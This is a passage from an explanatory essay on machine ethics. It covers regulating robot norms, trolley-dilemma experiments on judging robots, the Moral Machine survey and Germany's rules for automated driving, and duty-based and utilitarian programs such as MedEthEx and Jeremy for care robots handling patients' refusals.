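This is a good objection to enforcing values directly, but regulators can enforce norms instead. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom divided a complete rule into five parts: whom it applies to; what action it covers; whether that action is required, allowed or forbidden; under what conditions; and what happens if someone breaks the rule. A hospital could write, "The operator must not let a delivery robot ask a wheelchair user to leave a lift while another lift is working, or we will withhold the month's fee." Anyone can check whether an operator has broken this rule.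 But it is so specific that it doesn't protect a man on crutches. In other areas, courts deal with this problem by combining exact rules with open standards such as "reasonable care", whose meaning becomes clearer case by case.

One objection to the requirement is that it would delay useful robots. Suppose a lifting robot would prevent ten back injuries a year among a hospital's nurses. A six-month ethics review would then lead to five injuries that the robot would have prevented, so the review would do more harm than good unless it prevented at least that much harm.

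Defenders of the requirement should accept this reasoning, because nurses' back injuries matter morally too. It supports a short review for a gripper that works behind a fence and a longer one for a robot that lifts frail people out of bed. Early review can also save time later, since changing a design is usually easier than recalling machines. Still, part of the objection remains, because reviewers have reason to be too cautious. A reviewer who approves a robot that hurts someone can expect public criticism, but hardly anyone notices the injuries that a delayed robot would have prevented.

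Finally, firms may use the requirement to appear ethical. A company can publish principles, appoint an ethics board and go on building the same robot. Customers may then trust the company more than they should, and legislators may see less need for a law. This objection has some support from McNamara and colleagues, who found that a code of ethics made no significant difference to developers' decisions.

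Van de Poel's distinctions suggest how to deal with this objection. A company's principles are evidence only of the values it intends. A buyer can also ask for tests of how the robot behaves in proper use, and for records of what happened to people after other customers installed it. The objection is therefore a reason to check a company's claims. It still holds where nobody has the power or money to check, and a voluntary requirement there could be worse than no requirement.

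### Should robots sometimes do what would be wrong for a person?

Even if robots should conform to moral values, it does not follow that they should do what a good person would do in their place. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves question whether they should in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing". Their argument depends on the difference between consequentialism and deontology. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Deontologists believe there are also constraints, which make some acts wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. A typical constraint forbids killing an innocent person to save several others.

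Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Constraints apply only to moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. So a robot that kills one person to save four violates no constraint, just as a falling rock violates none.
4. Where no constraint applies, only the outcome is left to judge by.
5. Therefore, robots should bring about the best outcome, even where a person who did the same would act wrongly.

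The philosopher Jen Semler (2025) reports that Talbot and his co-authors deny robots moral agency because robots lack phenomenal consciousness (there is nothing it is like to be one). But a robot that is not a moral agent cannot have a duty to produce good outcomes or a duty not to kill, so the "should" in their conclusion cannot apply to the robot. The philosopher Seumas Miller similarly holds that if robots are not moral agents, this is a barrier to their having the rights and duties of an institutional role. A robot nurse would not have a nurse's duties, so the hospital would have to answer for those duties.

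The conclusion can therefore mean only that it would be better if robots acted in this way, and it leaves open whether anyone may build them to do so. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves themselves deny that their argument makes it permissible for humans, who are moral agents, to create such robots, according to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book that contains their chapter. An engineer who programs a robot to kill one person whenever this saves four is still bound by whatever moral constraints there are, even though a machine does the killing, just as a man who sets a trap is responsible for the harm it does.

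The constraints' demands on the engineer are less clear, because she acts before anyone is in danger. Imagine a mine with five workers who swap places at random, so that each day four ride in a train and one works alone on a side track. If the train's brakes fail, each worker has a four in five chance of dying with a robot that never diverts the train, and a one in five chance with a robot that does. All five might choose the second robot in advance, and the engineer could then say that she had treated nobody merely as a means to save the others. She could not say this if the same man always worked on the side track, since he would bear the whole risk for his colleagues' benefit.

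Even a robot programmed to consider only outcomes should not divert the train at the first sign of trouble. If the probability that the four will otherwise die is *p*, diverting the train saves 4*p* lives on average and kills one person. It is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than one in four, and an unreliable brake sensor could easily put *p* below that.

Predictability is also a practical reason for robots to follow the same rules as people. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* observes that people are far more predictable to one another because they know the norms of their community. A miner may step onto a side track because he trusts that nobody will send a train at him. People could learn different rules for machines, but they would have to know which rules a particular robot follows.

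### The runaway train experiments

In 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, that tested whether people hold robots to a different standard. Participants read that a train carrying four miners in a coal mine had lost its brakes and steering and would crash into a wall. A repairman or, in another version, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" could switch the train onto a side rail, which would save the four but kill a miner working there. Participants judged whether diverting the train was permissible, learned what the repairman or robot did, and then judged how wrong this was and how much blame he or it deserved.

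Malle and his colleagues concluded that people more strongly expect robots than humans to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blame robots more if they do not. The evidence for the first conclusion was thin. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from 127 participants in the original study, they found that 73.5% thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train and 65.4% for the human, a gap that chance could easily produce.

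Later experiments mostly found that Americans apply the same norm to humans and robots. Komatsu and colleagues ran one experiment in Japan with the original story. They ran another in Japan and the United States with a harsher story, in which opening a chute stops the train but drops a worker to his death. Chen and Xie tested the original story again with 1,002 American adults in August 2025.

| Experiment | Country | Permissible for the human | Permissible for the robot |
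|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, switch | US | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch | Japan | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute | US | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute | Japan | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Chen and Xie, switch | US | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Only the two Japanese samples show a clear difference between robot and human. The difference in blame has been more consistent. Across both countries, participants in the chute experiment gave the robot an average of 23.7 points of blame for letting the four die and the human 14.3, although the difference was not significant among the Americans alone. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 report by Malle and colleagues on thirteen studies, which found similar norms for humans and robots but less blame for humans than for robots when they fail to act.

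This does not mean that people want robots to sacrifice someone. In the chute experiment, participants blamed the robot much more for acting (42.4 points) than for doing nothing. About a quarter of the Americans and a fifth of the Japanese who read about a robot in that experiment rejected it as a target of moral judgement, saying, for instance, that it was only a machine or that its designers were to blame. The researchers left these people out of the comparison, so the results describe only people who were willing to judge a robot.

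The details of the story also matter. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, illustrated the story with drawings and found the difference in blame for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. They also report that the difference can disappear when the wording emphasises the victims' plight. In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023), Chu and Liu found similar norms for humans and robots when the choice was to divert a trolley. When the choice was to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, more participants thought a robot should do it than thought a human should.

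Some research suggests a broad pattern behind such differences. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a series of more than 80 experiments whose authors concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. Other results are hard to reconcile with this:

- *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a rescue at sea in which two drunk people have caused the emergency. People disapproved of a robot that saved the two instead of a single innocent victim, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.
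- When resources are scarce, according to research that Chen and Xie cite, people are more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit.
- In an experiment that PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports, participants found it less permissible for an AI than for a human to divert the trolley.
- Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, and not on whether it was human or machine.

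People evidently do not have one simple rule for machines, and certainly not the rule that machines should always save as many lives as possible.

### What public opinion can settle

Chen and Xie also tested whether reminding people of a robot's builders changes how they judge it. When the story didn't mention engineers, 71.1% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train. This fell to 61.8% when the story said that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. When asked about the engineers instead, 62.9% thought it permissible for them to program the robot to divert the train. Participants also judged what should happen. When the story didn't mention engineers, 78.7% said the robot should divert the train, while 65.3% said engineers should program it to do so.

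This suggests that many people, too, regard the builder as bound, and perhaps more strictly than the person at the switch. The evidence for the comparison is weaker, because 73.1% thought the repairman should divert the train, and the gap between him and the engineers fell just short of statistical significance. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to giving a machine such a decision at all. No choice of program would meet the second objection.

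Scheutz and Malle think that experiments of this kind can inform the moral and legal requirements robots must meet for their actions to be as acceptable as possible to humans. They are right that a manufacturer should know how people will react, since a robot that outrages its users may do no good. The experiments can also correct false assumptions, such as that nobody would tolerate a robot that sacrifices one person for four. Participants' explanations can alert engineers to moral considerations they have missed.

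But a majority can accept something without good reason. The experiments measure what people think is right in a short story, and deciding whether they are correct requires a moral argument. An engineer who wanted to follow people's answers also would not always know what to program. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible and also that it should be done.

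A robot's appearance also affects how much people blame it, which is another reason for caution. The findings of Malle and Scheutz suggest that a company wanting its robots to attract as little blame as possible should program its mechanical-looking model to divert the train and its humanoid model not to. The company would find it hard to justify that difference to the miner on the side rail.

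## Whose values should count when people disagree?

People disagree about whether a robot should be allowed to divert a runaway train, so however an engineer programs it, she will go against some people's moral values. A requirement to conform to human moral values therefore needs either values that people share or a fair way to choose among the values they don't share.

### Does disagreement show that nobody is right?

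Surveys can measure how much people disagree about morality. Moral relativism, by contrast, is a philosophical theory that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a standpoint, usually that of a society. A relativist would say that pressing an old man to take his tablets may be wrong by one society's standards and right by another's, and that there is no further fact about which society is right.

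Moral disagreement does not prove that neither side is mistaken. People once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and one side was wrong. Some moral disagreements also stem from disagreements about facts. Two nurses may disagree about a camera in a bathroom only because one thinks it prevents falls and the other doubts it.

Relativists have a better argument than the mere fact that people disagree. Astronomers had a way to settle their dispute, whereas well-informed people have disagreed about euthanasia for centuries. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that moral codes vary mainly because people come to approve of the way of life they already lead, rather than because some see moral facts that others miss. (He concluded that there are no objective values at all, which is a different theory from relativism.) His argument has some force, but it depends on his explanation being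 the best one, so it is weak wherever self-interest or poor information would explain the disagreement just as well.

Widespread agreement doesn't prove that a moral view is right. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that some views we now regard as prejudice, such as the belief that women should have a subordinate role, were once almost universal.

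Engineers don't need to settle whether moral relativism is true, because they face much the same problem either way. A relativist still has to decide whose standards apply to a robot that a Californian company sells to a Chilean hospital whose own staff disagree. Someone who believes in moral truth still has to deal with people who disagree about what it is, and being right would not by itself entitle her to impose her view on everyone who encounters the robot.

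### Forty million decisions about self-driving cars

The largest attempt to measure such disagreement concerned self-driving cars, which count as robots under the ISO definition. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website launched in June 2016 and later offered in ten languages. Visitors saw a car that would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session contained 13 such choices. The scenarios varied nine things: whether the characters were humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them.

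Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. The website varied several features at once, largely at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered with the others averaged out. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old characters. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. When the researchers grouped them by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion, no group reversed any of the nine preferences.

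The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers. They found three clusters, which differed mainly in how strongly people held each preference.

| Cluster | Main members | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Stronger preference for saving more lives |
| Eastern | Many Asian and Islamic countries, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
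| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Some of the variation followed people's circumstances. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Mackie's argument would lead one to expect this kind of pattern. The pattern is awkward for anyone who wants to program cars from the results, because inequality in a country doesn't make its rich people's lives more worth saving.

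### Why a poll is not an ethics

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris argued that agreement among citizens does not make it morally acceptable to program vehicles to spare some people and condemn others. Savulescu and colleagues make a similar point using a preference that the website never asked about. Many people would probably rather save members of their own ethnic group, but nobody should build that preference into a car, however strong it is. Awad and colleagues themselves did not want policymakers to treat the results as decisive. Visitors to the website had chosen to take part, so they did not necessarily represent their countries.

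A poll can also misrepresent what people want. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that a car should ignore a victim's age or gender. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simplified questions. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save the women, but 97.9% of another group chose to treat both equally when given that option.

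Awad and colleagues replied that "treat equally" is attractive partly because the phrase doesn't mention the killing. They also published data from 585,531 visitors to the website who had adjusted sliders whose midpoint meant equal treatment. Visitors most often chose equality for gender, fitness and social status, but they still clearly favoured the young. Each slider's starting position was estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and this may have influenced where people left it.

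Answers about age seem to depend heavily on the wording. In Bigman and Gray's main study, 77.3% of participants wanted cars to treat young and old equally, but this fell to 61.1% in a second study that described the option differently. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found that only 41% of 102 people wanted equal treatment. They had replaced "treat equally" with a definite rule, which was to stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. They did this because impartiality only specifies what the car should ignore, and a car that ignores age still has to hit someone. Across dilemmas about age, gender and status, participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random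 and 61% when it meant alternating.

Ignoring the public and programming a moral theory would still be a mistake. Savulescu and colleagues observe that the main theories conflict over these dilemmas and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose judgements also shift with how a dilemma is worded. They propose using public attitudes as one input to a deliberation that looks for coherence among attitudes, behaviour and ethical principles. Attitudes would have more weight where reasonable people disagree, and none where they turn out to be prejudice.

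### The German rule against choosing victims

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, took the opposite view on age a year before Awad and colleagues published their results. A former constitutional judge headed the commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, car-industry executives and a bishop. Its ninth rule prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" when an accident is unavoidable, so a car may not spare a girl over an eighty-year-old because she is younger.

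The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two statements are consistent if the difference is one of timing, as in the mine where the workers swap places. A policy adopted in advance can lower everybody's risk, whereas offsetting trades one identifiable person for others. The commission added that people who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the commission's report helped lead to Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving.

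The Moral Machine's results do not refute the commission's rule, since such a rule is partly meant to protect people from the preferences of a majority. But the case for saving the girl is a serious moral argument, not mere prejudice, because an eighty-year-old has already had the decades that she would lose. However, a car that ranked people by the years they have left would also put the chronically ill last. The commission's rule avoids this, but it would sometimes let a child die when many people would have saved her. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills some.

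### Residents, carers and makers

People in a nursing home disagree about everyday questions, such as how hard a robot may press someone who says no. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there.

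Everyone agreed that residents have the last word on refusing therapy, but all the groups except the residents wanted the robot to encourage them before accepting a refusal. Residents wanted to decide whether the robot walks them back to their rooms. Carers worried that some residents cannot judge the danger, and one said that safety comes first. For residents, respect included letting them assert their rights, while two relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority. Residents seemed willing to let the robot chat about their hobbies and old jobs, but the relatives did not want it to have information about the family.

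Five residents of one home cannot represent older people in general. But all the groups in the study cared about autonomy, safety and privacy and still wanted different robots, which shows how little we can learn about what people want from a robot by listing their values.

Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which experts from the care and care-robot industries ranked values drawn from group interviews with carers and care recipients. The experts ranked technological innovation and benefits to labour and health highest, and autonomy lower. Zhong and Schmiedel did not interview developers, and some of the experts came from care services, so this is only indirect evidence about the people who build robots. It at least suggests that a company should not rely on its own staff to guess how much residents care about deciding for themselves.

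Carers also differ among themselves. In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel describe, medical staff and caregivers considered a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff wanted to respect a request to stop filming, but caregivers saw watching as part of their duty. (The two groups largely agreed about an older person who ignores a robot's reminders to take medicine.) The findings led to software that analyses the position of a person's joints without storing the camera data. It still detects falls and addresses much of the worry about dignity, but it does not help someone who objects to any sensor in the bathroom.

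*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 people with a background in healthcare in the United States with 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of four robots, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or helped people walk. Both groups judged the robots ethically acceptable, with average scores between 5.8 and 6.5 out of 7. The group in Mexico and Chile had slightly more favourable attitudes but was less inclined to use the robots. Both groups doubted that robots belong in psychiatric or children's wards, where patients may not understand what the machine is. The study did not ask patients whether they share these doubts.

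### Human rights and overlapping consensus

One approach is to hold every robot to a minimum of human rights and leave other questions open. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without a dissenting vote, though eight countries abstained. Rights protect minorities from majorities, so they would rule out a car that chooses its victims by race, even if a poll favored it. The main difficulty is that a minimum leaves many disagreements unsettled. Everyone in the nursing home could accept a right to privacy, but one resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. Rights can also conflict, as privacy and safety do when a resident is in the bathroom.

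The political philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for their own reasons. A Catholic, a Buddhist and a utilitarian could all agree that a care robot must not trick patients into treatment. The Catholic might appeal to human dignity, the Buddhist to right speech, and the utilitarian to the harm done when patients stop trusting their carers. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in 2020. He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He thought that human rights might already have such a consensus worldwide.

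However, the consensus may be only verbal. In Londoño and colleagues' study, participants in both groups wanted robots to be fair. The Americans tended to mean that a robot's software should not be biased against some patients, while the Mexicans and Chileans mostly meant that poorer hospitals and patients should be able to afford one. A developer who had tested her software for bias could honestly tell both groups that her robot was fair, even if a rural clinic in Chile could not afford it.

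### Letting those affected vote

People who cannot agree on a principle might still agree to vote. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including some of the Moral Machine's creators, proposed a system that learns a model of each voter's preferences and combines the models to decide new cases. Voting treats people as equals and can produce an answer even when they share no principle.

The best objection to majority voting is that a minority may lose nearly every time. If the 23 people in Zhong and Schmiedel's study had voted on whether a robot should press residents to do therapy they have refused, the five residents could have lost 18 to 5, even though they are the ones the robot would press. Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake would help, but someone would have to set the weights.

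Averaging people's preferences does not solve the problem of disagreement, because it can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Feffer (2023) explains why in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, a summary of work with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton. Suppose each person's priorities are represented by an arrow, and similar priorities point in similar directions. If 30% of people share one arrow, 70% share another, and the robot follows the average, the minority's influence shrinks as the two groups' priorities diverge. When cases are spread evenly, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the cases on which the groups disagree if the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart.

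Consultation is more flexible than a vote, because people can give reasons, and a good reason from one resident can change the design. But it gives people less power, since the company can listen and then do what it had already planned. Whatever method a project uses to draw out people's values and work them into a design, someone still has to decide who has the final say.

### Letting the user decide

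The philosopher Jason Millar argues that the user's values should often decide. He imagines a self-driving car about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls into the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar calls a machine that settles such a question on someone's behalf a moral proxy, and compares it with a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. Just as a doctor may not impose treatment on a competent patient merely because the doctor thinks it best, Millar argues, an engineer should not settle deeply personal moral questions for the user.

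In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose whose safety a self-driving car favours. Its settings would run from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passengers. Since the passenger would choose the setting, the law could hold her responsible for it, much as it holds a driver responsible for her driving.

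But Millar's patient mostly decides about his own body, whereas a passenger who turns the knob to egoistic also decides what happens to the child. A 2016 survey of nearly 2,000 people by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan suggests that many would choose that setting. Respondents thought that a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but would rather buy one that puts its occupants first, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Savulescu and colleagues report that 76% of participants preferred cars to save the most lives. On a scale from 1 to 100, however, their willingness to buy was 50 for a car that would protect them and their families and only 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

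Letting buyers choose their car's ethical setting can leave everyone worse off. In a town where people are pedestrians as often as they are passengers, and where an egoistic car saves its one passenger by hitting two pedestrians, everyone would be safer if every car were impartial. Yet each buyer makes herself a little safer by choosing the egoistic setting, whatever her neighbours choose. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments should set the rules for such cases. The German commission's rule also counts against the egoistic setting, at least when the victim had no part in creating the risk.

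A government that removed the choice could also discourage people from buying self-driving cars. Participants in the 2016 research were less likely to buy one if the law required it to save the most lives. Bonnefon calls this refusal an "ethical opt-out" in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out*. If self-driving cars prevent most accidents, a rule that keeps people in ordinary cars could cause more deaths than it prevents. This is a reason to combine such a rule with incentives to buy, but it does not give anyone a right to endanger pedestrians.

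User settings make more sense when they mostly affect the user. A mentally competent man can reasonably decide how often his robot reminds him to take his pills, and neither his daughter nor the manufacturer has a better claim to. His claim is weaker when a setting affects others, for example if he lets the robot repeat what his daughter has told it about her marriage. Then she should have a say too, and human rights limit what either of them may choose.

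### Do "human" values leave out animals?

The word "human" in "human moral values" can describe who holds the values or whom they protect. If it only describes who holds them, the requirement can also protect animals, because many people think cruelty to animals is wrong. But animals cannot vote, negotiate principles or adjust a robot's settings, and human rights do not cover them, so their protection would depend on how much people care about them.

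The German commission's seventh rule requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Most visitors to the Moral Machine would agree, since saving humans over pets was among their strongest preferences. But Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, complained in Scientific American that they put dogs ahead of criminals.

Savulescu and colleagues suggest that future generations may come to see the priority we give to humans as a prejudice. Even if they are wrong, the German rule arguably goes too far. Read literally, it would require a car to kill a dog to save a cyclist from a sprained wrist. It also mentions animals alongside property, although a dog, unlike a fence, can suffer.

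Many conflicts between robots and animals involve no danger to people. In 2021 Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 robotic lawnmowers on dead hedgehogs. None detected a hedgehog without touching it, and some would have caused serious injuries. Hedgehogs are active mainly at night, so a manufacturer could protect many of them by setting its mowers to run only in daylight by default.

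## What does each ethical theory ask of a robot?

People who agree on whose values should count can still disagree about what makes an action right. When a man refuses his medication, one nurse may think his refusal settles the matter because it is his body, while another may first want to know how ill he could become. Ethical theories develop such reactions into general accounts of right and wrong, and a designer who adopts one has to translate it into things a robot can perceive and compute. Robots that face this kind of choice are already in use. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot that can track its user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

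### Ross's duties, with numbers

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people justly, do good, avoid causing harm, and improve oneself. He called them prima facie duties, meaning each binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. He gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that without one, people could rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They set out to have a computer learn the missing procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

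They chose a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. Three duties are relevant, and each action gets a score for each duty, on a scale from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction):

- **Avoiding harm:** +2 if the action will probably prevent severe harm, −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented, ±1 for lesser harm, and 0 if no harm is at stake.
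- **Benefit:** +2 if the action will probably improve the patient's life significantly, −2 if the other action would have done so, ±1 for a smaller improvement, and 0 if neither action would help.
- **Autonomy:** −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A fully autonomous patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

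The program, MedEthEx, learned from four cases. The answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from Susan Anderson, the project's own ethicist, so the "consensus" was among only a few people. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
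| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery for a growth on his face, because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

Adding up each action's scores and choosing the higher total gives the wrong answer in the antibiotic case, where trying again would win by 3 to −2. Giving the duties different weights does not help, because no set of weights gives the right answer in both the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *a* must be smaller than *h* + *b*, but the antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *a* must be larger than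 *h* + *b*.

MedEthEx therefore used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules. It starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as better than every other. It then tightens the rule until it accepts all the right answers and rejects the same answers reversed. In the rule it learned, one action is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

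- it is at least 3 points ahead on autonomy;
- it is at most 1 point behind on harm, 3 behind on benefit and 1 behind on autonomy;
- it is at least 1 point ahead on harm and at most 2 behind on autonomy;
- it is at least 3 points ahead on benefit and at most 2 behind on autonomy.

A health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or to a large loss of benefit. There are 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal). Under this rule, the health worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals and challenges seven of the other nine.

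Suppose the man with the care robot refuses a vitamin that would do him a little good. Asking him again scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores 0, −1 and +1, even if we assume that he is confused. Accepting is therefore equal on harm, 2 points worse on benefit and 2 points better on autonomy. This meets the condition that allows small losses, so the robot should accept his refusal.

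If missing the drug is dangerous, asking the man again might score +2, +1, −1. If he is confused, accepting his refusal scores −2, −1, +1. Asking again is then 4 points ahead on harm and only 2 behind on autonomy, so the robot should ask again. But if his refusal is fully autonomous, accepting it scores +2 on autonomy and is 3 points ahead there, so the robot should accept it, even though he may die.

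The answer for the dangerous drug therefore depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which a robot can't easily judge when the man gives no reason. Doubtful cases will be common, since nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, according to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*. When the Andersons adapted the principle for a care robot, they replaced trying again with notifying an overseer. Under the published rule, a robot that assumed every refusal was fully autonomous would never notify anyone, while one that assumed no refusal was would treat a competent man's decision as a sign of impairment.

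Anderson and Anderson (2017) later gave a Nao robot seven duties, including honouring commitments, staying ready for use and preventing the patient's immobility. In one example, the robot chooses from six possible actions and reminds the patient. Warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy, and notifying the overseer scores −2. Michael Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune that the robot works out the right thing to do every hundredth of a second.

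### Duties without intuitions

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object that a robot trained in this way inherits the faults of ethicists' intuitions, which they say differ little from other people's. But their evidence is indirect. They admit in a footnote that the review they cite covers studies of whether ethicists live up to their beliefs.

Their alternative, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, derives duties from consistency. The designer writes each action plan in the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and the plan must pass two tests. Under the generalisation test, the reasons must still hold if everyone who has them acts the same way. Lying whenever it is convenient fails because nobody would believe the lies. The autonomy test rules out plans that interfere with what other people have coherently planned to do. Among the plans that pass both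 tests, the designer chooses one with the greatest expected benefit.

Hooker and Kim apply this to a drug that would only make a patient more comfortable. The Andersons say the robot should not notify anyone if he refuses it. Hooker and Kim, whose theory is also duty-based, reach the opposite conclusion. They deny that notifying violates his autonomy, because a patient who would rather nobody knew can still do everything he planned. Since they also assume that notifying brings more benefit, their principles favour it. They would object if the report made him lose privileges he meant to use, unless he had given informed consent beforehand.

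A robot following Hooker and Kim's rule needs to perceive little more than whether the man took his tablet and whether he has consented. The programmer has the harder job of stating the reasons honestly. An ambulance driver who uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss could pass the generalisation test by describing his reason so narrowly that hardly anyone else would share it. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true of his reasoning. Their account of autonomy still seems inadequate for a home, because a man whose robot reports every vitamin he refuses may have lost his privacy even if he can do everything he planned.

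### Adding up the consequences

Before they turned to Ross, the Andersons and Armen wrote Jeremy, a program that applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each action and each person affected, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from +2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the products for each action.

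With the vitamin, asking again would probably annoy the man slightly (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) and leaving him alone would cost nothing, so the robot should leave him alone. For the dangerous drug, the figures might look like this if he hates being reported and his daughter worries about him:

| Action | Man | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −2.0 |
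| Ask again | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Notify the doctor | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | +1 × 0.8 = +0.8 | −0.2 |

Under utilitarianism, the robot should notify the doctor because doing so would relieve the man's daughter. If only the man's feelings counted, the robot should ask him again instead. The robot also needs to predict the feelings of everyone affected, and Jeremy's scale is too coarse for medicine, since a stroke and a bad headache could both count as "very displeasurable".

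The Andersons gave up on utilitarianism because it can permit violating one person's rights for the sake of a greater total good, but others still defend it for machines. Della Foresta (2020) argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for machine ethics. In *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) propose an imaginary robot, HedonMed, that "satisfices", accepting any action with good enough consequences instead of searching for the best one. When it lacks time or information, it falls back on rules of thumb, as the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended for people.

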